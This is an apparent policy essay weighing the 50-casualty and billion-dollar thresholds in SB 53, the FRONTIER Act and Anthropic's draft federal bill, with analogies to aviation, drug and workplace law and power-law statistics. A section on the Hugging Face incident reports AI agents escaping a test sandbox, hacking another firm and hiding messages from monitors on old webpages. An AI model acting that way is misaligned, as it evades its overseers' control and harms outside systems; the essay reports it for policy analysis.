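| Cars | The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards | It must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, even if nobody has died |
| Airliners | The Federal Aviation Administration must approve the design | Federal investigators examine crashes, and the agency can ground the aircraft |
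| Medicines | The Food and Drug Administration must approve the drug after clinical trials | The manufacturer must report a serious, unexpected side effect within 15 days, even in one patient |
| Frontier models under SB 53 | A large developer publishes a safety plan and a summary of its risk assessments | It must report certain incidents within 15 days |

Car manufacturers also have to account for other people's bad driving. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to design a car that protects people in a collision, because collisions are foreseeable even though they are not the car's purpose. Hedger is right that the manufacturer isn't liable just because a customer speeds, but it can be liable if a badly designed steering column kills that customer in a crash.

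Defects that kill people one at a time can still cost manufacturers a lot of money. GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over the ignition switch, and its compensation fund paid about $595 million more. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017, agreed to pay $1 billion and went bankrupt.

Some industries have special rules for catastrophes. American guidance for airliners defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and calls for an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. After Bhopal, Congress had the Environmental Protection Agency require chemical plants to prepare risk management plans, which include an analysis of the worst possible release. That duty is very similar to SB 53's, but it depends on the quantity of a chemical at a site rather than a number of casualties.

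Supporters of SB 1047 made this comparison at the time. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, observed that federal regulators decide which drugs a company can release, while the bill didn't let the state decide which models a company could release. In a letter quoted by GZERO Media, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other academics complained that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Counting regulations proves little, since a hundred rules about refrigerators may cost less to follow than one rule about model testing.

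The industry can still reply that AI is subject to existing law. NetChoice pointed out that AI tools in healthcare already must follow federal rules on privacy and medical products. Andreessen Horowitz cited federal crimes that cover biological weapons, weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. But those criminal laws punish an attacker, usually after the damage, and nobody can prosecute a model that acts alone. In its letter, the firm also argued that developers' liability under existing law is limited, because contracts with users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. If that is right, existing law gives developers less reason to prevent large losses than the firm implied by citing those crimes.

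### What is left of the objection

Fifty casualties do not by themselves make an event extraordinary. Aviation law covers airliner crashes of that size without treating them as a special kind of catastrophe. Defenders of the AI laws must therefore also rely on the pathways to harm that the laws list, and on the fact that AI developers had almost none of the duties that aircraft manufacturers already have.

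The complaint about vague standards also still holds, although it concerns the duties more than the figures. Andreessen Horowitz noted that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use, and Lekas made a similar criticism of SB 53 a year later. An AI developer has no way to show that the chance of 51 casualties is acceptably low comparable to an aircraft engineer's testing of a part against a failure rate, so much of any plan will depend on judgement.

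OpenAI warned that SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", according to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, is a disclosure law that has delayed a lot of housing. Much of that delay comes from lawsuits by private opponents, whereas only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. OpenAI's fear is understandable, but it would be much more realistic if a later legislature let anyone sue over an inadequate plan.

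The cybercrime argument also reveals a real gap in SB 53, even though its arithmetic doesn't work against the current laws. SB 53 counts harm to which a model "materially contributes", even if the harm would have happened anyway. The version of SB 1047 that the business groups opposed in May 2024 was more favorable to developers on this point. According to SIIA, it covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model.

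Suppose a trained chemist who has already made a nerve agent asks a model to check his calculations, which saves him a day, and his attack then kills 60 people. The attack could count under SB 53 because the model gave expert-level help and arguably made a material contribution, even though the attack would have happened a day later without AI. The older wording would probably have excluded it. California could restore the older test without changing either figure. That would address the industry's complaint more directly than raising the threshold to 100 casualties, which would exclude this attack but still include the same chemist's attack on a larger crowd.

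## Weighing the objection that the figures are too high

In October 2026 safety advocates attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. California uses its figures to define what a safety plan has to cover, but the draft made them a condition for halting a model. Few of the advocates' arguments were about the figures. Most were about how imminent the harm had to be, who had to prove it and what the states could still do, and lower figures would have done little to answer those arguments.

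The objection that the figures are too high is strongest for incident reporting. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence for it, but lowering the figures would be a poor way to fix the problem.

### Anthropic's draft

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft bill that Politico published on October 16 would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

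Only the Commerce Department could seek an order, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The draft barred every other federal department and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and check each developer from time to time. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

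California's weapons pathway also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the draft was limited to biological ones, Commerce could not have used it to halt a model helping someone repeat the Tokyo sarin attack, however low the casualty threshold was. The draft's cyberattack pathway may have been wider than California's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes it as covering "AI-powered or -enabled" attacks, which would include attacks that a human directs.

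### How a planning figure became a test in court

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 as a disclosure law, arguing that the bill would create a level playing field where disclosure was "mandatory, not optional". Under such a law, the figures of 50 casualties and a billion dollars determine which risks a company has to write about.

In June 2026 Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for federal law, in which it recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53 (Anthropic, 2026). It also proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models, which SB 53 doesn't do. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the power was to cover models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The October draft combined the definition and the power, but added a requirement that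 the risk be imminent.

The figure works differently in the two settings because different people apply it. Under SB 53, the developer makes the first judgement, and if it is unsure whether an attack would hurt 40 people or 400, it can cover the attack in its plan by adding a few pages. In court, the government has to prove its case, and the developer has good reason to argue that the number is 40.

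Suppose tests show that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer's lawyers could point out that most past chemical and biological attacks killed far fewer than 50 people, and nobody could say for certain that the next one would be different. Showing that the threshold had been met could take weeks of expert testimony, even though a planner can use the same threshold with little difficulty.

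PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* gives a case in which a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage falls short of the threshold for federal intervention. That seems hard to defend if the damage is days away and a short pause would prevent it. But nobody can forecast the cost of a cyberattack closely enough to tell $900 million from $1.1 billion, so in practice the threshold would matter mainly as a point of dispute between the two sides.

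A billion dollars may not be too high a threshold for a halt, since the break-even loss in the earlier example was about $6.2 billion. A suspension of a few weeks would cost much less than that halt, so its threshold should be lower. A single number for every kind of halt, from a week's pause to a permanent ban, will therefore be wrong for some of them.

### The FRONTIER Act has the same figures

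The critics usually pointed to the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) for comparison. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day.

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with "50+ deaths or serious injuries" or "$1B+ in property damage" in a single incident. (The plus signs leave open whether exactly 50 would be enough.) The weapons pathway is wider than California's. It adds cyber weapons to the four kinds California covers, and it requires only that the model's help be unavailable to the public, whereas California requires expert-level help. If criminals used a model to build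 a cyber weapon and then ran the attack themselves, the incident would therefore fit the federal definition but probably not California's.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use of the figures | Deciding what a plan must cover | Plans, audits and emergency orders | A condition for a court order, among other uses |
| Timing of the risk | Foreseeable | For an order, "present or impending" | For an order, imminent |
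| Who can halt a model | Nobody, under this law | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| When a court gets involved | Only over penalties | After the order, if the developer objects | Before the order |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

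The bill that safety advocates held up as the stronger one also makes 50 casualties or a billion dollars a condition for halting a model. It would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would stop states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53. The most important difference is that FRONTIER halts the model before the dispute is settled, while Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running until the government wins.

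The FRONTIER Act may also define an imminent risk more loosely. The sponsors' summary defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which, read literally, covers a risk that is present now even if the harm might not come for a year. A judge might not accept that reading, since it would make the word "imminent" almost redundant.

One part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies less on a fixed number. Licensed evaluators would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the act defines as one that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh. An evaluator could therefore treat a risk to 60 people very differently from a risk to 60 million. But harms below the threshold don't count as catastrophic risks, so a model likely to cause a dozen separate attacks with 40 casualties each might still pass.

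### Which objections are about the figures

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected most directly, writing in his newsletter, thezvi, that complaints about the figures being too high were valid. He said the figures had always been a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and companies that wanted them higher. By his account, opponents before 2026 could defeat a lower figure by inventing alarming examples of what it might cover. He thinks the summer's incidents have changed that, because supporters of a lower figure can now point to real examples.

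Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, mentioned the figures without objecting to them, but he criticized almost all of the provisions around them. His comments, which Mowshowitz reproduced at length, make three complaints about the blocking power. The catastrophe has to be imminent. Commerce has to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent it, and the court gives that explanation no deference. The court also has to consider the harm an order would do to the developer and others, but it has no instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

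Lowering the figure would not help Commerce show that an attack is imminent. Suppose testers estimate a 10% chance that someone will use a model to kill 1,000 people within a year. With an expected toll of 100 deaths, the risk is surely material under SB 53. But if nobody knows who the attacker might be, Commerce could easily fail to show that the attack is imminent. Cutting the casualty figure from 50 to five would not change this, because 1,000 deaths exceed both.

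Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the draft would make it harder for a court to restrict an AI that "threatens all humanity". Human extinction would exceed any figure a legislature could choose, so people who worry mainly about extinction have reason to care whether the figure is low only if smaller disasters give warning of larger ones. This is the precursor argument.

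Another reason imminence is a poor test for a model's release is that anyone can keep a copy of published weights, and no later order can recall them. The last chance to prevent an attack may therefore come months before it happens. A better test would be whether waiting would leave the government unable to prevent the harm.

The burden of proof is harder to judge. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in the Transformer article *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings, and that the judge would not have to defer to either of them. Judges ordinarily decide disputed facts for themselves when they hear requests for injunctions, so the lack of deference is less unusual than it sounds. The problem is that the government would have to win the whole argument before it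 could stop the model.

Calvin's complaint about one-sided balancing is probably his weakest. A judge would weigh the harm to the developer only in a case about an imminent catastrophe, and would be very unlikely to overlook the catastrophe itself. Still, a clause on the harm from doing nothing would be easy to add and would remove the doubt.

The objections to preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, don't depend on the figures. The draft would have replaced state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In Calvin's reading, it would also have stopped state courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. State courts have general powers to order a defendant to stop doing something dangerous, and those powers don't require 51 casualties. Eight states suing OpenAI have already asked for an order against further testing of advanced models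 until the company has adequate safeguards, according to Mowshowitz.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, made this complaint along with one about timing. He found the draft close to Anthropic's June framework and asked how anyone could think that was enough after the summer's incidents. He also argued that the draft was weaker in some places than existing state laws, including on reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. His point about types of risk is right if the weapons pathway was limited to biology. It is also a better reason than the figures to call the draft weaker than California's law, since both use the same figures.

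Hashim's other main complaint was that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Together with preemption, this would mean that only Congress could make stronger rules. This bears indirectly on the figures, since a badly chosen number does less damage if someone can change it. The FRONTIER Act is only a little better in this respect. The sponsors' summary says officials could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but mentions no power to change the 50 casualties or the billion dollars.

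Advocates had shown similar priorities a month earlier. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Encode, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to Senate leaders with what they called the minimum for a federal law. They wanted binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and they didn't want weaker federal laws to replace strong state ones. The letter doesn't mention a casualty or damage figure.

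*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report, describes opposing criticisms of the draft. Senator Wiener said it did too little to protect the public, while David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned that a lower threshold for counting a system as a frontier model would hurt startups. Sacks's complaint is about which models a law covers, so it is not evidence that anyone in the industry wanted a higher casualty figure.

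### A mixed verdict from Charlie Bullock

Charlie Bullock of LawAI was the most favourable of the prominent commentators. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing a bill, which other leading developers had not done. He liked the draft's requirement for ongoing audits and thought it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did, though he suspected the access clause had constitutional problems.

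Bullock still considered the draft weaker than FRONTIER in two important ways: it lacked rulemaking power, and its emergency shutdown authority was weaker. He also criticised the draft for not requiring auditors to be licensed, since they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This matters for the blocking power because Commerce might depend on an auditor to learn that a model was dangerous.

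He was fairer than most to the case for a weak shutdown power. Someone who takes AI risk seriously might still want to limit that power, he wrote, if they don't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic has grounds for that distrust. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

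But a high severity threshold gives little protection against this kind of abuse. An official who wants to punish a company can claim that its model threatens $1 billion of damage as easily as $100 million. Quick access to a judge, a short time limit and a duty to publish reasons would protect the company much better, and none of them requires the government to wait for a larger disaster.

### Anthropic's reply

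Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics on October 18. He wrote that the draft's risk threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" and that it did not free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. But he added that it was "still probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that a national standard would be as strong as possible.

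His first point explains where the numbers came from but doesn't justify their new use. California's legislators never had to decide whether 50 casualties was the right threshold for halting a model, because SB 53 doesn't require halting models. As far as the record shows, they didn't base the number on a calculation even for its original use in planning.

The point about liability is correct and important. Cimino said the draft preserved state common law on liability, so the victims of a disaster with 12 casualties could sue as they can now. The Illinois shield bill, SB 3444, would instead have used its figures to take claims away.

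Cimino's claim that the blocking power would not replace national security authorities or export controls is harder to accept. Politico reported that the draft explicitly barred other federal officials from suspending a model, and Calvin read it as also restricting state courts. Cimino's claim and Politico's report can both be true only if those other authorities do not extend to suspending a model, or if the text contains an exception. The bill should state which is the case.

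Cimino also compared the blocking power with how courts act on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary dangers, whereas mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He added that even under the workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

The comparison is worse for Anthropic's draft than either man suggested. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets a court act on a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause "death or serious physical harm". It sets no minimum number of victims, so a trench that might collapse on one worker is enough. The harm must be likely either immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger, which is close to the last-chance test suggested above. To protect the employer, a temporary order issued without notice lasts at most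 five days. A federal AI law could adopt all of these terms.

There is one good reason to set a minimum level of harm for AI, even though the workplace law has none. Closing a trench for a day costs a builder a few thousand dollars, but withdrawing a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it. The workplace law is no guide to what the minimum should be.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in have triggered anything?

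Mowshowitz tested the figures against the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that without $1 billion in damages or 50 deaths, "it would not trigger anything", although he said any reasonable person would accept that it should have been reportable. Tom's Hardware describes several OpenAI models breaking out of their testing environment and hacking Hugging Face, with agents leaving messages for one another on defunct webpages and old wikis.

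The next table applies the reporting triggers in SB 53, which New York copied into the amended RAISE Act, and those in the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act.

| Trigger | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to model weights | No, because it requires death or bodily injury | Only if the agents reached a frontier model's weights |
| Loss of control | No, because it requires death or bodily injury | Yes, probably |
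| The model deceives its developer | Arguable | Arguable |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | No, because the harm was too small | No, because the harm was too small |

Two of these triggers fail in California and New York because no injury was reported, and they would still fail if the casualty threshold were ten.

The developer's main problem is the deception trigger. Agents that hide messages from the people monitoring them are arguably using deception to get around monitoring. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but that exclusion may not apply to a test designed to measure hacking skill. The state would then have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that agents able to break into one company could do a billion dollars of damage at another. OpenAI could reply that these agents did no such damage.

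The figures matter indirectly here, since lowering either one would make it easier to show an increased catastrophic risk. But the state official who said in August that the hack did not meet the threshold evidently wasn't persuaded that this trigger applied.

Mowshowitz is therefore probably right that California's law required no incident report, and right that it should have. New York's amended act could not have required one either, because it doesn't take effect until January 2027. He is mostly wrong about why California's law didn't. Cutting the figures by nine-tenths, to five casualties and $100 million, would probably not have made the break-in reportable, but deleting the words about death and injury from the loss-of-control trigger would have.

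The word "anything" is also too strong. A company whose agents had just broken into another firm could hardly leave the break-in out of the next summary of internal risks that SB 53 requires it to send the state. But that summary could arrive up to three months later, so it is a weak substitute for a prompt warning.

The FRONTIER Act would do better. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, says that three of its four reporting triggers require no harm at all, and reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. The post's author isn't a lawyer, but the reading is natural. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, seems to read it the same way. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Houchin cited that week's news of a breakout as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

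Anthropic's draft would probably also have covered the break-in. Cimino said the draft required a report when a model "breaks containment and gains access to outside systems", which describes the Hugging Face case almost exactly. The draft therefore went further on reporting than California's law, although both used the same figures.

Blocking is a separate question, for which the break-in would have been useful but insufficient evidence. The draft's test concerned the risk of harm, so Commerce would not have had to wait for a billion dollars in losses. It could have argued that the same agents were likely to attack a bank or a power company next. OpenAI could have answered that it had already shut the agents down, and a judge who accepted that would have found no imminent harm to prevent.

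### The Senate draft and what has happened since October

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a third federal proposal. Semafor reported in September that developers and advocacy groups had seen the text but the public had not, so the public did not know whether it used California's figures. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which is narrower than any of the lists discussed so far.

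The reports agree more about the government's proposed powers. Reuters reports in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the senators were considering a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, also reports a power to block models and an override of state AI laws. A duty of care would partly make up for a badly chosen figure, as it would have under SB 1047.

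The talks stalled over enforcement. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power. Its position fits the October draft, in which Commerce had to go to court each time, and suggests that Anthropic cared more about who could stop a model than about the size of the harm.

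Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would also have to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, which is sensible whatever the figure is, since an order is useless if nobody can carry it out.

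Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that by October 20 Anthropic had promised to rewrite its draft's language on preemption, which Cimino had called "not precise enough". Cimino's commitment on the figures was vaguer, and they had not changed when the law firm Baker Botts described the draft on November 5. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the firm also noted that none of the incidents that leading developers had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage.

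The midterm elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws that are less strict.

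Trahan released a summary of the new version on November 19, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither account mentions a change to the thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. If federal law became a minimum that states could exceed, its thresholds would matter less, because California could set lower ones for its own planning and reporting duties.

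Senator Cruz said in November that he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. President Trump, who has repeatedly said that little regulation is needed, could veto any agreement. A federal blocking power may therefore not become law soon, which gives Congress time to choose a figure for it deliberately instead of borrowing one from a law about safety plans.

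## Judging whether a low figure guards against far larger disasters

Many supporters of AI safety laws worry mainly about disasters that could kill millions of people. Such a disaster would exceed any plausible threshold, so they usually justify a low threshold with the precursor argument, that smaller events share causes with much larger disasters and may come before them.

The precursor argument is a good reason to make developers plan for a wide range of harms. It is a much weaker reason to choose any particular number of casualties, because some of the most useful precursors injure nobody.

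### The argument step by step

The argument combines three claims:

1. Disasters that could kill millions would come through the same pathways as smaller ones. A model that can guide a novice through growing one dangerous pathogen may be able to help with a worse one.
2. A legislature that waits for proof of the largest disasters will act too late.
3. A threshold of 50 has no upper limit, so a developer has to plan for everything from 51 casualties to 51 million.

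Supporters tend to make these claims separately. In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting "until concrete harms materialize" would almost certainly be too late. The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored that bill, applied similar reasoning to incident reports under SB 53. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says governments need to hear about incidents so they can intervene "before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes".

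Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois liability shield, has worked out the most detailed proposal for using liability for smaller harms to guard against far larger ones. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. A bankrupt developer can't pay for a million deaths, and nobody could sue after human extinction. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* therefore proposes adding punitive damages to smaller cases that share a cause with those disasters. A developer whose model injured ten people might then also owe money for the much larger disaster it had risked. This would require a change in the law, because American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on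 harm that didn't happen.

The claim about the missing upper limit supports a low threshold less than it seems to, because a threshold of 5,000 deaths would also make developers plan for millions of deaths. A threshold of 50 adds disasters that kill between 51 and 5,000 people, and including them helps against the largest disasters only if work on smaller ones also applies to larger ones.

### How far fifty is from a global catastrophe

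Scholars who study the largest risks use a much higher scale. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) count a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, as a global catastrophe, but not one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake. They leave the range in between vague and see no need for a precise cut-off.

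California's billion-dollar threshold is much closer to the scholars' scale than its casualty threshold is. Their lower example has 200 times as many deaths as the casualty threshold, but only ten times the damage of the billion-dollar one. Both of their examples work out to $1 million in damage per death, while California's figures work out to about $20 million per casualty.

The two scales also have different purposes. Bostrom and Cirkovic were defining a field of research, so a vague boundary did little harm. They treated existential disasters, which would cause extinction or permanently and drastically reduce the quality of life, as a separate category because nobody could learn from one and try again. That is the strongest reason for studying smaller events, provided there is something to learn from them.

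In the book's foreword, the astronomer Martin Rees points out that when an early steam boiler exploded, the result was horrible but had an "upper bound". Some of the events that SB 53 lists have one too. An attack that injures 60 people with gas in a station is a poor precursor of a global catastrophe, because the gas can't spread to another continent. A failed attempt to release a contagious virus, which can spread that far, could be an excellent precursor even if it infected only three people.

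### The mathematics of heavy-tailed harm

In many kinds of disaster, small events are common and a few enormous ones cause much of the harm. Statisticians call this pattern heavy-tailed. The simplest version is a power law:

P(X > x) = (x / m)^(−a)

Here X is the number of casualties in an event that has passed a threshold m, x is a larger number, and a determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Enormous events are more common when a is smaller.

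*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) fitted a power law to the death tolls of terrorist attacks since 1968 and reported an exponent of 2.38 for the chance of an attack of a given size. The exponent for the chance of exceeding a given size is one lower, so a is 1.38, or about 1.4.

If a is 1.4, then 38% of events above 50 deaths also exceed 100 (2^(−1.4)), so raising the threshold from 50 to 100 would drop about 62% of the events. About 1 in 1,700 exceed 10,000 (200^(−1.4)). California and New York also count serious injuries, but using the paper's exponent for deaths and injuries combined changes the results only slightly, with 64% of events dropped and 1 in 2,500 exceeding 10,000.

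The next table shows how much depends on a.

| Events with more than 50 casualties | a = 1.4 | a = 1.0 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share dropped by raising the threshold to 100 | 62% | 50% | 29% |
| Share that exceeds 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 14 |
| Share that exceeds 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 140 |

The middle column is close to what Clauset and colleagues found for attacks in industrialised countries. The last column matches their estimate for chemical and biological weapons. That estimate would be alarming if it were reliable, but it is based on only 19 attacks, and they acknowledged that their count for the largest, 5,012 casualties in the Tokyo sarin attack, was too high.

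The events that a higher threshold would drop are also the least harmful ones. If a is above 1, events larger than x cause this share of all the casualties above the threshold:

(x / m)^(1−a)

If a is 1.4, events with between 50 and 100 casualties make up 62% of all events but cause only 24% of the casualties. Events with more than 10,000 casualties cause 12%, though only 1 event in 1,700 is that large. If a were 1.1, these largest events would cause 59% of the casualties. If a were 1 or less, the formula would give no finite average, and nearly all the expected harm would come from the largest events possible given the world's population.

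The lower a is, the less a planner gains directly from preventing small disasters, and the more the value of those precautions depends on whether they also prevent enormous ones.

### What smaller events can teach

Lowering the threshold gives investigators more events to study. When a = 1.4, about 2.6 times as many events exceed 50 casualties as exceed 100, and about 9.5 times as many exceed 10 as exceed 50.

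Even so, counting casualties is a slow way to learn about the largest disasters. Suppose AI had already caused 50 disasters above the threshold, and regulators estimated from them that a was 1.4. The standard error is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of events, or 0.2, so the true value could plausibly be between 1.0 and 1.8. The share of disasters exceeding 10,000 casualties could then be as high as 1 in 200 or as low as 1 in 14,000. If a is in fact 1.4, the chance that none of the 50 would have exceeded 10,000 is 97%, so regulators might wrongly conclude that nothing so large could happen.

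A later study, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012), is more encouraging. Clauset and Woodard removed the September 11 attack on New York from their data, so the deadliest remaining attack had killed about 500 people. From the remaining attacks, they estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one as deadly as September 11 between 1968 and 2007. They got similar results using only attacks from before 2001. In 2000, someone could therefore have worked out from the smaller attacks that one killing thousands was quite plausible.

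This doesn't prove that small and large attacks have the same causes. The 2007 paper's claim that there is "no fundamental difference" between them is about statistics. The paper also reports different exponents for attacks with guns, explosives and fire, yet the combined data fit a single power law very well. A mixture of quite different kinds of attack can therefore produce a smooth curve.

There are several reasons to doubt that the curve would fit AI:

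- **The weapons.** About 87% of the attacks in the 2007 data involved explosives or firearms. None involved a model acting on its own.
- **The assumption of stability.** Clauset and Woodard assumed that whatever produces terrorism stays roughly constant, and they said this was unlikely to hold in the long term, partly because technology changes. A model that gives novices expert help is exactly such a change.
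- **The shape of the tail.** Two other curves fit their data acceptably. A power law makes an attack the size of September 11 three times as likely as one of these, the log-normal, does, and the two diverge further at larger sizes.

*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) illustrates the danger of relying on the past with the example of assassinations of American presidents. In 1864, anyone forecasting from historical data would have predicted none in the next 40 years, but there were three.

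The 1 in 1,700 figure is best read as an illustration of how rare enormous events can be among those that pass a low threshold, not as a forecast for AI.

### Do small and large accidents share causes?

Industrial safety specialists have argued about this since the 1930s, when H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, published a ratio of accidents to injuries. He claimed that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes how later authors redrew the pyramid based on this ratio with other layers and numbers. Many companies concluded that if they cut minor injuries, deaths would fall in proportion.

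Heinrich's evidence cannot be checked. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety consultant Fred Manuele noted that Heinrich changed the ratio between editions without explanation and that his original files no longer exist. Manuele (2011) urged the profession to drop the idea that fewer accidents mean equally fewer severe injuries.

Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors quoted in the same magazine article, noticed with his colleagues in the late 1980s that the hazards killing workers were unrelated to those causing sprains and strains. He said Heinrich's triangle was "a huge barrier" to getting this across to senior management. Marriott's *Triangular Fallacy* goes further, arguing that work on minor accidents does harm because it draws attention away from the most dangerous activities.

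On the day the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, managers from BP and Transocean were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost anyone a day's work. The record was accurate, but it covered accidents such as falls and crushed fingers, which have little to do with whether the cement in a well will hold.

But the critics haven't shown that small events are useless. Four months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, gas surged into a well under another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after the crew there had also accepted a pressure test as successful. Nobody was hurt. The presidential commission that investigated the Gulf spill found that the lesson never reached Deepwater Horizon's crew. The surge was a far better warning than any number of minor injuries, because it had nearly the same cause as the disaster.

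*Beyond the Safety Triangle* gives a simpler example, in which an object falls from a crane and may kill someone, graze them or miss. The cause is the same each time, and the result depends on luck. Heinrich's theory also has some broader support, since *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites a statistical study that confirmed it for workplace accidents. European accident figures form a rough pyramid too, but *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) leaves open whether the minor accidents can teach us much about the serious ones.

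The Campbell Institute, a workplace safety organisation, takes a sensible middle position. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Classify a Near Miss on Its Potential for Serious Injury or Fatality*, the institute thinks only a fraction of near misses could have led to a death, and that these have different causes from the rest. A company should look for those near misses and study them closely, whatever the actual injuries were.

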